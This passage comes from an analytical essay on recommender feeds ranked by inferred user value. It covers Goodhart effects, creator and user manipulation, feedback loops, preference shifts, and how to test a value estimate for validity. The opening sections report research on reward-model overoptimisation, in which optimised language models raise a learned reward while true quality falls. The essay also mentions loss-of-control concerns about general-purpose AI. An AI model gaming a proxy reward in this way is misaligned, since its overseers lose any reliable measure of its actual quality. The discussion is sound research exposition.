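where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and $d$ measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the original ones. More precisely, $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the entire gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Sixty times as many candidates moved $d$ only about 30% further.

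Larger reward models and more data gave better results, while models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Random noise alone does not explain the fall in the gold score. If the noise had met the assumptions of the shrinkage formula, the gold score would have kept rising, only more slowly than the small model's score.

These experiments are from 2022, and the gold model was a stand-in for human judgement, so the numbers should not be applied to today's models or to feeds. In later work on when such failures occur, Gans treats this kind of training as shifting probability towards responses with a high learned reward. He finds that the training helps when the reward is stable and matches true quality, but can amplify errors when the reward is misaligned.

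### Staying close to the old ranking

Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score the model could reach at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Stopping early helps only if developers know when to stop. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, and should therefore limit it on principle. Their concern is that general-purpose AI could cause an irreversible loss of control. A recommender company can usually reverse a change, so it can optimise in stages and look for the point where value peaks, provided it has some evidence of value that doesn't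 come from the score. In the two-group example, no amount of optimisation helps, because every step away from the old feed makes the feed worse.

A company could instead limit how much it increases any kind of post's share of the feed. If argumentative posts can at most double their share, they rise from 11% to 21%, and the true value falls from 0.493 to 0.476 rather than to 0.35. Choosing posts at random from the top-scoring half has the same effect. This method is a quantiliser, which Cross and colleagues suggest as an alternative to full optimisation.

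Such a limit works best against rare errors. If one post in 10,000 is a dangerous hoax with a perfect score, doubling its frequency to two in 10,000 still leaves it very rare. But choosing at random from the top 10% would fill the feed with argumentative posts, since they make up 11% of the total and all score higher than friends' posts.

The limit also removes most of the gain when the score is right. If users did value 60% of argumentative posts and 48% of friends' posts, full optimisation would raise the true value by 0.107, while doubling the share of argumentative posts would raise it by only 0.013.

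According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a system can get an arbitrarily high measured reward for a small KL penalty while its true reward stays low. The bound on value helps here because, by a standard inequality, the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can't change by more than $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the loss of true value to 0.1 per post. Again, this limit covers only the harm that $V$ includes.

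Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a more targeted restriction that holds the omitted attributes fixed, so any gain in the objective is a real gain. For example, a company could keep the share of friends' posts constant and use the score only to order posts within each group. But the company has to know which attributes to protect, and the score would still misrank argumentative posts among themselves if the ones that draw the most replies are the worst quarrels.

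### Refitting as the feed changes

If the model is accurate only for the old feed, the designer can change the feed gradually and keep refitting the model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a similar process can guarantee improvement if, at each step, the designer bases the objective on the attributes that matter most at that point and the system changes things slowly, without sacrificing anything needlessly.

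Without that knowledge, refitting can still make the feed worse. Suppose the company in the two-group example moves towards whichever kind of post scores higher, and after each small step it learns the true values and recalculates its pooled estimates, so that they are right on average at every step. As argumentative posts spread, the value estimated from a reply falls. The process stops when they make up 69% of the feed, because a reply is then no evidence either way and both kinds of posts score 0.40. The true value of the feed is also 0.40, down from 0.493.

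A company that refitted its estimate only after replacing the whole feed would keep switching between argumentative posts and friends' posts. On a feed of argumentative posts, the estimate after a reply is 0.3, so friends' posts score 0.38 and argumentative posts score 0.35. Once the feed contains only friends' posts, the estimate rises to 0.95, so argumentative posts score 0.675 and friends' posts score 0.51. Separate estimates for the two groups would solve the problem immediately, but the company would first have to suspect that the groups differ.

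### Ranking by the worst case

A company that suspects this but has no data to confirm it could score each post under several plausible models and use the lowest score. Suppose that in one model replies mean the same thing everywhere, and in the other users value only 30% of the argumentative posts they reply to.

| | Friends' posts | Argumentative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Replies mean the same everywhere | 0.48 | 0.60 |
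| Replies differ between groups | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Worst case | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The worst-case rule puts friends' posts first, which is correct if the second model is true. If the first is true, the feed loses 0.12 in value for every argumentative post it leaves out. A less cautious company could average the two models, weighting each by how likely it thinks that model is to be true. It would then show argumentative posts first only if it gave the first model a probability above 57%.

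The worst-case rule protects against a mistake only if one of the models accounts for it. If neither model allows for people getting tired of their friends' holiday photos, the rule will still fill the feed with them. But adding more and more pessimistic models eventually makes the rule useless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system might sacrifice any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the choice with the best worst case is to switch the system off immediately.

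This kind of caution also favours established creators. A new creator's post with a plausible range of 0.3 to 0.9 would rank below an established creator's post with a range of 0.40 to 0.45. The company would then never gather the data that could narrow the new post's range. In Besbes and colleagues' model, the platform discovers what a minority of its users love by showing uncertain items.

Gans's work suggests that a company that wants to be cautious should usually train its model to predict probabilities accurately and apply the caution afterwards. Under his conditions, building preferences into training loses information that no later adjustment can recover. His conclusion can reverse when it takes people too much effort to use detailed probabilities well, but a ranking program doesn't have that difficulty.

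### Giving the score limited weight

Meta gives its survey score for Reels only a modest influence on the ranking, which should limit the damage if the score is wrong. How much protection this offers depends on the other scores in the formula. Suppose the old ranking scores friends' posts 0.6 and argumentative posts 0.4, and the company takes a weighted average of the old score and the value estimate. Argumentative posts rank first only if the value estimate has more than 62.5% of the weight.

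If the old scores are instead 0.51 and 0.50, a weight of 8% is enough to reverse the order. A small weight can therefore have a large effect wherever the old scores are close, which may be common among posts that have already passed several rounds of selection. Directly limiting how much the feed can change is safer than relying on a small weight.

If the company limits the weight of the value estimate, it also loses most of the benefit when the estimate is good. In the first case, an estimate with a weight of 20% would never put argumentative posts first, even if users actually valued them more.

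And it offers little protection if the rest of the formula makes the same mistake. An old ranking based on predicted replies would already favour argumentative posts, so it would not offset a value estimate that favours them too. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures of the same goal so that their errors partly average out. This works to the extent that the errors are independent. Replies, quote tweets and time spent on a post may all rise during the same quarrel, so averaging them would leave most of the error.

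## What changes when users and creators respond to the target?

In the two-group example, the company only chose among existing posts, and users didn't change their behavior. On a real platform, creators and users respond to what the ranking rewards, which changes the data behind a value estimate. Suppose people linger on 20% of the posts they value and 2% of those they don't. With a prior of 0.5, a model estimates a 0.91 probability that someone who lingers on a post values it. If the creators of the unvalued posts learn to begin with "wait for the end", people may linger on 10% of those too. The true probability then falls to 0.67, but the model will keep estimating 0.91 until the company refits it.

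### Creators copy what ranks well

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated creators who keep adapting to a ranking system that never changes. The setting is AI search rather than a social feed. A language model ranks documents for a query, and creators rewrite their documents to move up. The simulation covered six domains, including retail, news and debate, with 20 queries per domain and 5 to 10 competing documents per query. Each of its 20 rounds had three steps:

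1. The language model ranks the documents.
2. A statistical model compares the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability and density of citations, and picks the five that best predict success.
3. A second language model rewrites about 29% of the losing documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average, with instructions to preserve the facts.

Every five rounds, a third language model scored each document for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

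Resembling the winners was a weak sign of quality at the start and a weaker one by the end. The rank correlation between resemblance and quality fell in all six domains, by between 0.018 and 0.107. In news, it fell from 0.164 to 0.060. Average quality barely changed in several domains and rose in retail, so the documents did not generally get worse.

Rewriting alone might have caused the decline, so Gao, Su and colleagues also ran a control in which creators moved towards randomly chosen features. In the control, the correlation rose by 0.001 in retail and 0.014 in debate, and fell by 0.036 in news. In the main version, it fell by 0.047, 0.065 and 0.104 respectively. This supports their explanation, though the debate correlation started at 0.009 in the control, compared with 0.104 in the main version, so there was little correlation to lose.

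The simulated creators saw cleaner feedback than real ones get, and the ranker was a general language model rather than a value estimate. For deployed feeds, *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites press reports about Facebook. Leaked company documents record complaints from European political parties that a change to the algorithm had forced them into more negative messages. The head of BuzzFeed warned Facebook that its 2018 weights encouraged publishers to produce divisive content. Both claims come from people whose reach depended on the ranking, and both concern ranking by a weighted sum of engagement, not by inferred value.

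### Why the most faithful behaviour may not deserve the most weight

Milli, Pierson and Garg propose that designers judge each behaviour by three properties:

- Value-faithfulness is how much more likely a user is to respond in this way to a better item than to a worse one.
- Variance is how much the prediction of the behaviour would change if the company trained its model on a different sample of data. It tends to be high for rare behaviours.
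- Strategy-robustness is how costly it is for creators to attract the behaviour without improving the item.

In their model, two creators compete for first place in one user's feed. The system's prediction of behaviour $j$ for creator $i$'s item is

$$y_j(i) = v(i) + b_j(i) + \xi_j(i) + e_j(i),$$

where $v$ is the item's value, $b_j$ is the user's bias towards responding in this way, $\xi_j$ is random prediction error and $e_j$ is the creator's effort to manipulate the behaviour. The system ranks the items by a weighted sum of these predictions. If $\text{VF}_j$ is the behaviour's value-faithfulness and $\sigma_j^2$ its variance, the weights that most often put the better item first are proportional to

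$$\frac{\text{VF}_j}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

Suppose the predicted like differs by 2 units between the better and the worse item and has a variance of 4, while the predicted click differs by 1 unit and has a variance of 1. The like is twice as faithful, but the click should get twice the weight because its variance is a quarter as large.

| Weight on likes | Weight on clicks | Chance that the better item ranks first |
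|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 76% |
| 2 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 84% |

A latent-value model describes what an actual like means, but the company ranks by predicted likes, and those predictions may be poor. A designer who takes weights from the latent-value model should also consider how well the system predicts each behaviour, unless the prediction model already shrinks uncertain predictions towards the average.

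In this model, manipulation by creators does not change which weights are best for users. Suppose a creator gains 1 from ranking first, and loses $e^2/2$ from raising likes by $e$ units or $e^2/20$ from raising clicks by the same amount. With the weights that are best for users, each creator raises the predicted click by about 1.2 units, more than the genuine difference between the items. Both creators do this, so their efforts cancel out and the better item still ranks first 84% of the time. The creators still lose from the effort, so the weights that are best for them favour behaviours that are hard to manipulate.

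The cancellation depends on both creators facing the same costs. If only the creator of the worse item manipulated the signals this much, the better item would rank first just 65% of the time. The cancellation can also fail when the cost of manipulation is very low, a case missing from the paper's proof. If the cost for clicks in this example fell to $e^2/40$, the creator of the worse item would do better to give up than to match its rival.

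Milli, Pierson and Garg tested the formula on links shared on Facebook in 2017, from a dataset of about 70 million links. They assumed that a "love" reaction meant the user valued the link, and measured the faithfulness of likes and the other reactions by their correlation with "love". They then ranked each month's links using weights estimated from the month before.

The weights that accounted for variance yielded more total value than those based on faithfulness alone. They also did better than Facebook's own weights at the time, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. The variance-based weights were highest for "love" and "wow", whereas those based on faithfulness alone were highest for "love" and "like". The top links contained less misinformation and came from higher-quality sites, although the formula did not optimize for either.

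This was an offline test on real data, so nobody saw the new rankings and no creator could respond to them. "Love" is also a doubtful measure of value, since few people would press it on a useful report about an earthquake. The test ranked links by predicted reactions per view but measured value by total reactions, so a set of weights could score well by favouring links that more people happened to see.

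### Clicking for someone else's feed

Users also adapt. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2026) and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. On TikTok, for example, readers have organised to boost books by marginalised authors. Those clicks may be misleading evidence of what the readers themselves want to read, but they can help the system serve other people.

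Fedorova and colleagues explain this with a model of collaborative filtering, in which a system uses some people's ratings to infer what others like. The system can't learn every taste, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of ratings. It measures a pattern's strength by its singular value, which is larger when more people share a taste or express it more strongly.

Suppose 100 people rate only a popular novel, nine others rate only a niche novel, and every rating is 1. The two patterns have strengths of $\sqrt{100} = 10$ and $\sqrt{9} = 3$. A system that keeps only patterns stronger than 4 discards the niche readers' pattern and recommends the popular novel to them.

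Now suppose 20 of the popular novel's readers also rate the niche novel 0.8. The weaker pattern's strength rises to 4.3, so the system keeps it and the nine get the novel they want. The 20 helpers still get the popular novel, because they rated it higher. But if all 100 helped, the strength would fall to 2.3. Nearly everyone who rated one novel would have rated the other, so the system could no longer separate the two tastes.

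The company may benefit too, because its recommendations become more accurate and it logs more engagement, even though the helpers have no personal interest in the niche novel.

Fedorova and colleagues also simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers keep lists of books. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it after adding boosts for ten little-known authors. The campaign included 80% of the readers of the most popular books. Before the campaign, the model recommended Allan Stratton's book to 10% of the test readers who had it on their lists, and afterwards to as many as 100%. Overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2%.

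These results are encouraging, but there were only 10 to 26 such test readers per author. A model that recommended the ten books to everyone would also score 100% on this measure, and its overall accuracy might barely drop if those books were rarely options for other readers.

### Campaigns against a negative anchor

People can also coordinate to suppress content. Fedorova and colleagues mention mass negative reviewing but leave its effects to future work. A latent-value model with a rare negative anchor could be especially vulnerable to such campaigns.

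In the earlier example, people pressed the anchor on 0.4% of the posts they replied to and 2% of the posts they didn't value, so the value estimate after a reply was 0.8. Suppose the logs contain 100,000 replies, 400 of them with the anchor. Then 1,000 campaigners each reply to a post they want to suppress and press the anchor. The anchor rate after a reply rises to 1.4%, and the value estimate falls to 0.31, provided the campaign is too small to change the anchor's overall rate. The true share of valued posts among those with a reply falls only from 0.80 to 0.79.

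The campaign adds 1% to the number of replies but more than triples the number that come with the anchor. It also lowers the score of every post likely to draw replies, including posts the campaigners have never seen. This is only a calculation, but it suggests a company should limit how much any group of accounts can contribute to the anchor's rates. A survey like Meta's is harder to flood because it appears in randomly chosen sessions, though campaigners could still answer it dishonestly.

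### Training on the system's own choices

Even if nobody is trying to influence the ranking, the logs show only what people chose from what the system offered them. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. At each step, every user chose the item with the highest value of

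$$n^{-0.8} \times \text{known utility},$$

where $n$ is the item's position in the list and known utility is the part of its benefit that the user can foresee. To beat the first item, the second had to look 1.7 times as good and the tenth 6.3 times as good. A system that treats these choices as pure preference is partly learning from its own ranking.

Chaney and colleagues compared systems trained once with systems retrained at every step. They measured how much the items consumed by pairs of similar users overlapped, relative to the overlap under an ideal recommender that knows everyone's utility. After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, it rose above that level for every method except random recommendation, without a matching gain in utility. The users who got the least utility tended to be those whose behaviour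 had become most like their neighbours'.

The comparison is imperfect because the retrained systems started with 10 steps of randomly recommended new items and the others with 50. None of the systems estimated latent value, but refitting the Twitter model could also create a feedback loop. That model's value estimate after a click was 0.65 because people clicked on the algorithm's notifications 1.44 times as often as on random ones. Suppose Twitter had used this estimate to build a new ranker that favoured clicks and raised the ratio to 2. Refitting the model would then have given 0.75, and the next ranker would have favoured clicks even more. The estimate could keep rising without people valuing any more of their notifications, because the designers assume that people value half of them.

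Chaney and colleagues recommend that companies record which system produced each recommendation and weight the data to correct for that system's influence. In preliminary tests, weighting increased utility and reduced the excess overlap. Weighting would not fix the Twitter model's loop, which comes from the assumed share of valued notifications.

### When recommendations change what people value

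If recommendations change people's preferences, a later value estimate can be accurate and still partly measure the system's own influence. Suppose a woman's enjoyment of political quarrels rises from 0.3 to 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, after a year of seeing them in her feed. A new survey would correctly show that she likes quarrels, and the company could take this as proof that its recommendations had been right from the start.

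Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system optimised for long-term engagement has an incentive to change users' preferences, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. For example, a platform may have more videos of quarrels than of gardening. A system that scores one item at a time lacks this incentive, but it can still change preferences as a side effect.

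They propose that companies estimate these changes before they deploy a new recommender. A model learns from past data how people's preferences develop in response to what they see, then simulates how they would develop under the new system. The company compares the result with changes it considers safe, such as those that random recommendations would produce. If $x_t$ is the item chosen at time $t$, $u_t$ the user's preferences under the new system and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ their preferences after a safe change, the difference is

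$$D = \sum_t E\bigl[x_t^{\top} u_t - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\bigr].$$

Each term compares how much the user likes an item now with how much they would have liked it after a safe change. If random recommendations would have raised the woman's enjoyment of quarrels only to 0.4, each quarrel she watches at the end of the year adds 0.5 to $D$.

In simulations, the learned model predicted preference changes almost as well as a model given the true rules. By a measure of this kind, a recommender optimised for long-term engagement did 35% worse than one that considered only the next choice, which did 40% worse than one with a penalty for unsafe changes.

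The simulated users follow an existing theoretical model of preference change. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had not yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice. Their method also assumes that the company knows how preferences lead to choices, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

Deciding which changes count as safe is also a value judgement. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measure will penalise some harmless systems. If a man discovers chess through his feed and plays happily for the rest of his life, that would count as a large shift, because random videos would probably never have led him to chess.

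## How can one check that the target tracks what users value?

When a company ranks by a misidentified value estimate, the average estimate rises and the ranking appears to be working. To discover the error, the company needs evidence from outside the score about the estimate's validity, which is how reasonable it is to treat the estimate as a measurement of value.

Educational researchers and psychologists have the same problem with exams and personality tests. *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook from three American professional associations, distinguishes five kinds of validity evidence, based on: a measurement's content, the cognitive processes behind people's responses, the measurement's internal structure, its relations with other variables, and the consequences of using it. Milli and colleagues describe all five for recommenders but tested only the internal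 structure of their Twitter model.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these ideas to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. They argue that many harms people attribute to algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the way a system measures it. In their view, validity is always a matter of degree, so passing a test strengthens the case for an estimate without proving it valid.

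### Do the recorded behaviours cover value?

Evidence about content shows whether a measurement covers everything that matters to the construct. Milli and colleagues would doubt any value estimate built from the logs of a platform that recorded only clicks. They conclude that platforms need to give people richer ways to respond.

A company could test this by asking people about notifications they ignored. In the earlier football example, suppose 40% of those who ignored the alert with the final score were glad to have received it, compared with 5% of those who ignored the teaser. To distinguish the two alerts, the company would have to record a new signal or give the model the text of each alert.

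Milli and colleagues did not run such a test. Their model covers more than a dozen behaviours, but several measure how long someone stayed, and all could be missing when a person reads a useful alert on a locked phone.

Jacobs and Wallach add that when people disagree about what a construct means, the designer should state, before looking at any data, which meaning the measurement is for. Otherwise, two people with different meanings in mind could look at the same results and disagree about whether the estimate had passed.

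### Why did people press the button?

Milli and colleagues recommend research into why people use the buttons on a platform. Similar research on reading tests asks students to think aloud as they work, which can show whether some students get high marks by always picking the longest answer rather than by reading well.

The Twitter model assumes that nobody presses "See less often" on a notification they value. The company could test this by asking a random sample of people, just after they press the button, whether they were glad to get that notification, and whether they pressed because of its subject, its timing or the number of notifications they receive.

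In the earlier example with a prior of 0.5, people pressed the anchor on 1% of all items, 0.4% of those they replied to and 1.2% of those they clicked. The table shows how much the value estimates change if the assumption is violated and some of those presses were on valued items.

| Share of presses on valued items | Value estimate after a reply | Value estimate after a click |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
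| 10% | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 0.25 |

If interviews showed that 30% of presses were on valued items, the estimate after a reply would be impossible, and the company would know that something else in the model was wrong too. The order of the two behaviours is much less sensitive to this share. A reply ranks above a click until more than half of the presses are on valued items, when the anchor becomes a sign of approval and the order reverses.

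Milli and colleagues added the arrows that doubled the estimate for clicks because of their explanation of why people often click first. They could have tested that explanation by interviewing users, but they did not.

### Do the estimates fit together?

Evidence about internal structure shows whether the parts of a measurement relate to each other as theory predicts. Milli and colleagues did perform this test. Simpler versions of their model produced negative probabilities and treated clicks as evidence against value, but the full model passed.

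Jacobs and Wallach would also test reliability, or whether similar inputs give similar outputs. They cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

To test reliability, a company could randomly split three days of logs in half and fit the model to each half. Any difference between the results would be noise. The company could then fit the model to two different weeks. If those results differed more, either people's habits had changed or the estimate was sensitive to something irrelevant.

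Another check is to vary the arbitrary choices in the data. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that added up a claimant's wages over a month starting on the day of their claim. Someone paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to have earned two salaries in one month, and lose benefits as a result. Twitter made a similar choice when it attributed an opt-out to every selected notification seen in the previous day. If a 12-hour window gave very different estimates, Twitter's estimates would partly reflect the choice of window.

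Milli and colleagues report no repeated fits or alternative windows. A model could pass all these tests and still be wrong, because it could score quarrels as good conversations every week.

### Do other measurements agree?

Comparing the estimate with something outside the model provides evidence about how the estimate relates to other variables. Milli and colleagues suggest checking whether it predicts people's survey answers about what they value, but they did not do this for Twitter.

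The company could ask users whether they valued each item in a random sample, then group the answers by estimate. If users say they valued 60% of the items that scored 0.9, either the estimates are too high or the survey uses a different definition of "valued". The company should also check whether the estimate predicts answers better than a simple click prediction does, and whether it does so for different items shown to the same person. Without this second comparison, the model might do well only because it identifies users who tend to answer positively.

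Jacobs and Wallach describe two checks. Convergent validity requires that measurements of the same construct agree. Discriminant validity requires that measurements of different constructs be related only as far as the constructs themselves are. For example, a value estimate that rose and fell with how often people press any button would probably be measuring a habit.

Agreement with another measurement is only as informative as that measurement. Jacobs and Wallach cite COMPAS, a system that American courts have used to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. It counts arrests as crimes, so its scores would probably agree with those of other systems that make the same mistake. Similarly, a value estimate that relies heavily on replies would agree with a "conversation quality" metric that also counts replies.

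### What happens when the company uses the estimate?

An estimate can pass every test on old logs and still make a bad target, so the effects of using it are also evidence. Milli and colleagues say that designers should reconsider a value estimate if more people complain or quit once a company ranks by it. A company can test for this by randomly assigning users to the old or new ranking and comparing complaints and departures. Milli and colleagues report no such experiment.

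Jacobs and Wallach would look beyond the people in the experiment, because using a measure can change what it measures, as when teachers teach to the test. A recommender company should therefore also check whether creators change what they post.

### Would a second anchor give the same answer?

The Twitter model relies on one button, its anchor, to define what its estimates of value mean. A company can test that anchor by refitting the model with a different one, such as a "show more like this" button that people press only on items they value. If both anchors meet their assumptions and the graph is correct, the two versions should give the same estimates apart from noise. Milli and colleagues used only one anchor, so they could not make this comparison.

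It helps if one anchor expresses approval and the other dislike. Suppose people press "see less" on 2% of the items they don't value and "show more" on 4% of those they do. They value 70% of the posts they reply to, but people who reply also press every button 20% more often than others do. After a reply, they therefore press "see less" on 0.72% of posts and "show more" on 3.36%. If the model ignores this habit, the two anchors give

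$$1 - \frac{0.72}{2} = 0.64 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3.36}{4} = 0.84.$$

The habit pushes the estimates in opposite directions, so the gap between them reveals the problem. Two negative anchors would both have given 0.64, and their agreement would have wrongly suggested that the estimates were accurate.

A gap between the two anchors does not show which one is wrong, or whether both are. The buttons may also measure different things, if people press "see less" to stop interruptions and "show more" to get more of a subject. Even when the positive and negative anchors match, both can be wrong. For example, people who can't resist celebrity gossip may often press "show more" and never press "see less", then regret staying up late to read it.

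### Does the same score mean the same thing for everyone?

Jacobs and Wallach discuss a healthcare system that selected patients for extra help by predicting what their care would cost. Costs were meant to stand in for needs, but they also depend on access to care. Researchers compared Black and white patients with the same predicted costs and found that the two groups' health was not comparable. Only 18% of the patients the system selected were Black.

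The equivalent test for a recommender compares survey answers across kinds of posts and groups of users for items with the same value estimate. In the two-group example, a survey of 50 replies to friends' posts and 50 replies to argumentative posts would have made it obvious that the two kinds of reply mean different things.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a comparison between groups of users. The study compared 715 X users' feeds with their basic human values, and measured the correlation between the values expressed in the posts people responded to and the values they professed. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and a negative correlation means that people tended to respond to posts at odds with their values.

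| Response | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In both parties, replies were a worse guide to people's principles than likes or reposts. But the data contain only 961 labelled responses from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of responses, which suggests about 65 replies. That is too few to say confidently that a reply means something different for Democrats than for Republicans. There is stronger evidence that X's ranking as a whole amplified posts that were further from Democrats' values than from Republicans', and Epstein and colleagues found the same difference when they repeated the study.

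Comparisons between groups can also raise false alarms. A company that tests 100 groups at the usual 5% level should expect about five apparent differences by chance, so it needs to confirm any it finds with new answers. It will still miss differences it doesn't think to test for.

### What if a different guess had gone into the model?

The simplest check needs no new data. The designer changes one assumption, refits the model and sees how far the estimates move.

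The Twitter estimate for clicks is a good one to check because it depends on two guesses, that users valued none of the random notifications and half of those the algorithm chose. One could instead assume that users valued 20% of the random ones, and that the fitted data have the same click rate as the algorithm's notifications. Milli and colleagues do not report this case, but it can be worked out from their equations.

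Only the ratio between the two click rates matters, so let people click on 10% of random notifications and 14.4% of chosen ones, which matches the ratio of 1.44 that the published estimate implies. If $c_1$ is the click rate on valued notifications and $c_0$ the rate on unvalued ones, the new guess gives

$$0.2\,c_1 + 0.8\,c_0 = 10\%, \qquad 0.5\,c_1 + 0.5\,c_0 = 14.4\%.$$

The solution is $c_1 = 21.7\%$ and $c_0 = 7.1\%$. By Bayes' rule, the value estimate after a click is 0.5 × 21.7 / 14.4, or about 0.75. Under the original guess, the rates are 18.8% and 10%, and the estimate is 0.65. Both guesses reproduce the two click rates exactly, so one can't tell which is right from click data, however much one collects.

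The same calculation for other guesses, and for opens, gives the following estimates.

| Share of random notifications valued | After a click | After an open |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.96 |

If users valued half of the chosen notifications, any guess above about 31% makes the estimate for an open exceed 1. We can therefore use the logs to rule out those guesses, but a wide range of lower ones remains possible.

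The change can also reorder notifications, because it raises scores more for opens than for clicks. For example, one combination of behaviours that includes a click might score 0.80, and another that includes an open might score 0.78. If users valued 20% of the random notifications instead of none, the scores would be 0.858 and 0.866, and the second would rank higher.

Behaviours other than clicks and opens might help to narrow the range. If users valued 20% of the random notifications and 50% of the chosen ones, no behaviour could be more than 2.5 times as common among the chosen ones as among the random ones, even one that people showed only when they valued the notification. A higher ratio, such as the 56 implied earlier for lingering, would rule out that pair of guesses. Milli and colleagues publish no behaviour rates for the random notifications.

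A survey would be more direct. If users valued 20% of the random notifications and 20 people were each asked about one, the chance that all 20 would say they did not value it is about 1%. So even a few honest answers would help estimate a number that the designers had to guess.

### Surveys after launch

Before a launch, a company can survey people only about the items the old ranking shows them. In the two-group example, the answers to such a survey would have matched the model's estimates on average, and only a survey of the new feed would have revealed the error. The company therefore needs to survey people again under the new ranking, about randomly chosen items, and to survey a comparison group that still has the old one.

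It should keep these answers out of the training data. Otherwise the same question serves as both the target and the test, as may have happened with Meta's Reels survey. A differently worded question is an even better test, because the model hasn't learned the quirks of its wording.

The smaller the harm, the more survey answers the company needs to detect it. In that example, the share of valued posts falls from 49% to 35%, and the company needs about 200 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If the company only doubled the share of argumentative posts, the share of valued posts would fall from 49.3% to 47.6%, and it would need about 14,000 answers from each group for the same chance. With a 2% response rate, it would have to show the survey about 700,000 times to each group.

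### Keeping some users on the old ranking

Some harm takes months to appear. People may enjoy a more provocative feed for a few weeks and then tire of it. A company can look for such delayed effects with a long-term holdout, a small, randomly chosen group of users who keep the old ranking after everyone else has moved to the new one. The company can then keep comparing the two groups.

A company that surveys users to compare two rankings also has to count the people who leave. Suppose 100 people get the old ranking and 100 get the new one, half of each group is satisfied, and the new ranking causes 20 of the dissatisfied people in its group to delete the app. A survey of those who remain would find 63% satisfied with the new ranking and 50% with the old one.

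A holdout also misses harm that reaches both groups. If creators respond to the new ranking by writing angrier posts, people on the old ranking will see them too. Suppose the new ranking directly reduces the share of posts people value by 5 percentage points, and the creators' response reduces it by another 4 in both feeds. The comparison will show a loss of 5 points when the real loss is 9. To measure the full loss, a company could introduce the ranking in only some regions, if people in different regions rarely see each other's posts. It would then have only a few regions to compare, instead of millions of users.

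### When a good proxy points the wrong way

Companies rarely want to wait months before deciding on a change, so they usually rely on a proxy metric, which they can measure early and expect to move with the outcome they care about. The surrogate paradox occurs when a change improves a good proxy but worsens the outcome.

A change can raise the proxy and still lower the outcome if it also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy. Suppose each extra article someone reads per week makes them 1 percentage point more likely to be using an app a year later. A new headline style gets people to read two more articles a week, which should add 2 points. But the headlines also annoy people, whether or not they click, and this subtracts 5 points. Reading goes up and retention falls by 3 points, even though the relation between reading and retention hasn't changed.

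The paradox can also occur without any such route. Suppose that coming back the next day makes casual users 5 percentage points more likely to stay for a year and regular users 60 points more likely. A change raises next-day visits by 20 points among casual users and lowers them by 10 points among regular users. If the groups are the same size, next-day visits rise by 5 points on average. One-year retention rises by 1 point among casual users but falls by 6 points among regular users, so average retention falls by 2.5 points.

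A value estimate is open to the same problem, as the two-group example showed.

### Testing a proxy against past experiments

A company that has run many experiments can check how often its proxy pointed the right way. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, turns this into a reliability score,

$$R = 0.6\,C + 0.2\,D + 0.2\,(1-F).$$

Here $C$ is the correlation between a change's effect on the proxy and its effect on the long-term outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. $D$ is the share of experiments in which the two effects were in the same direction. $F$, the fragility rate, is the share of user groups in which the proxy moved opposite to the overall long-term outcome.

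Amudala tested the score on 80 simulated experiments with public data. Fifty were random slices of one advertising trial with 14 million observations, and 30 came from a short-video platform with about 7,000 users. Early engagement scored 0.80 for advertising and 0.62 for video. Decisions based on early engagement matched those based on the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time on average.

That figure is weak evidence, because the long-term outcome favoured launching the change in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video ones. A rule that launched every change without looking at data would have matched just as often. One of the advertising proxies had a slightly negative correlation with the long-term outcome across experiments, yet still led to the right decision every time. To test a proxy properly, a company needs past changes that turned out badly as well as ones that turned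 out well.

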